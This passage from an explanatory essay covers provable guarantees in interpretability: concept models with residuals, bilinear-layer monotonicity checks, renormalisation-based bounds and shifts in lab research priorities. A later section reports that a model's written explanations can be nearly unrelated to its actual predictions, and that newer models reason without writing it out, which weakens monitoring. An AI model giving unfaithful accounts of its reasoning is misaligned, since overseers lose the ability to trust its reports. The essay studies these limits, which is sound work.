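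All four models detected concepts accurately, and the one with an unrestricted residual did slightly better than the one that used only concepts. A test of concept detection would therefore not have revealed that the concepts had lost most of their influence. The residual gave the model another way to predict the next token.

In the isolated design, the concept part learns independently of the residual, which receives the concept part's predictions and learns to improve them. Switching the residual off therefore recovers exactly the model that training on concepts alone would have produced. The architecture guarantees this, but it does not guarantee that changing a concept has the same effect whether the residual is on or off, a property that only the training objective encourages.

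In Barbiero and colleagues' experiments, switching off the residual returned the isolated model's perplexity to roughly the level of the model that used only concepts. Most of the isolated model's ability to predict text therefore came from the unconstrained residual. Adding the residual back improves accuracy without making the model any easier to understand, so the results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design".

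### Layers whose behaviour follows from their weights

Another approach is to choose layers that are easier to analyse, whether or not their inputs have names. Each unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, so the layer has none of the on-off units that complicate proofs about ReLU networks.

Suppose a unit with inputs a and b, both between 0 and 1, computes (a + b)(2a − b) = 2a² + ab − b². Its slope in a is 4a + b, which is never negative, so the output is monotone increasing in a. Its slope in b is a − 2b, which is −2 when a is 0 and b is 1, so the output is not monotone increasing in b.

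The same check works for any number of inputs and units. Multiplying out the products gives one coefficient for each pair of inputs, so the slope in any input is a weighted sum of the inputs. The lowest value of that slope in a box is the sum of the lowest values of its terms. The check therefore proves or disproves monotonicity in the box without a solver.

Finding the highest output over a box is harder, because the problem includes the maximum-cut problem as a special case, and no known method is fast in every case. If the domain is instead all inputs whose squared entries add up to 1, the highest output is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix of coefficients, which standard software computes quickly.

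These results hold for one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of up to four inputs and ten layers produce products of up to 1,024, so the slope is no longer a simple sum. Language models also contain other operations between these layers. A user also learns very little from a proof that the output rises with the 57th input of a middle layer unless the inputs have a known meaning. Barbiero and colleagues raise this objection to other changes in architecture, such as removing most of a network's connections, because these changes restrict how a model computes but not what its components mean.

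### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

Any readable account of a large model has to leave out most of it. A worst-case guarantee would need to limit the combined effect of the omitted parts on the output, not just the effect of each one. If an explanation keeps 500 of 33,000 concepts and each omitted concept can add at most 0.001 to a score, the 32,500 omitted concepts could together add as much as 32.5.

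*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes tackling this problem with renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for deciding which small-scale details matter at a larger scale. For example, a physicist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every molecule. The aim is to group a network's internal features in a similar way at different levels of detail, and to bound the influence of whatever is left out at each level.

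Existing tools can produce features at different levels of detail. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, might find one feature for scientists, while a larger autoencoder might find separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want to know when such a division matches how the model organizes information.

Their paper is a research agenda. They hope for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" that show when fine detail is safe to ignore, and they do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. One difficulty is that physics supplies natural scales such as distance and energy, while researchers still have to find the right scale for a neural network. A developer can't use this programme to certify a model today, whereas the proofs for monotone and additive scoring functions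 already exist.

### Constrained parts inside a model that nobody fully understands

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that Anthropic already needs interpretability to catch and investigate misaligned behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

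Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Barbiero and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's predictions were locally almost independent of the information behind its written explanations.

Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that design flaws in an early image model made neurons look more tangled than they are. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what a neuron usually responds to does not limit its response to an unseen input, so a guarantee would still need a proof.

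The main argument for constrained components is that they don't require a complete account of the model. The lender can prove how the score depends on roof damage without understanding the network that estimates it. A constrained component can also limit the system's final output. If the software uses the higher of the concept model's risk and another network's, the final risk can never be lower than the concept model's, whatever the other network outputs.

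The main argument against applying the constraints to learned features is that this can leave the hardest part of the problem, estimating those features, unsolved. An unfamiliar type of roof causes errors in the estimator, before the constrained function is applied. A readable formula with familiar names may then make the result look better supported than it is. Concepts alone can also lose much of the information a task needs, as the small language models show, and restoring it through a residual weakens what the developer can prove.

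The approach therefore suits decisions that depend on a few concepts someone can measure separately. A lender can send inspectors to a random sample of houses and to every house with an unusual roof, then compare their findings with the estimator's values. There is no comparable check for a language model with thousands of concepts for every token.
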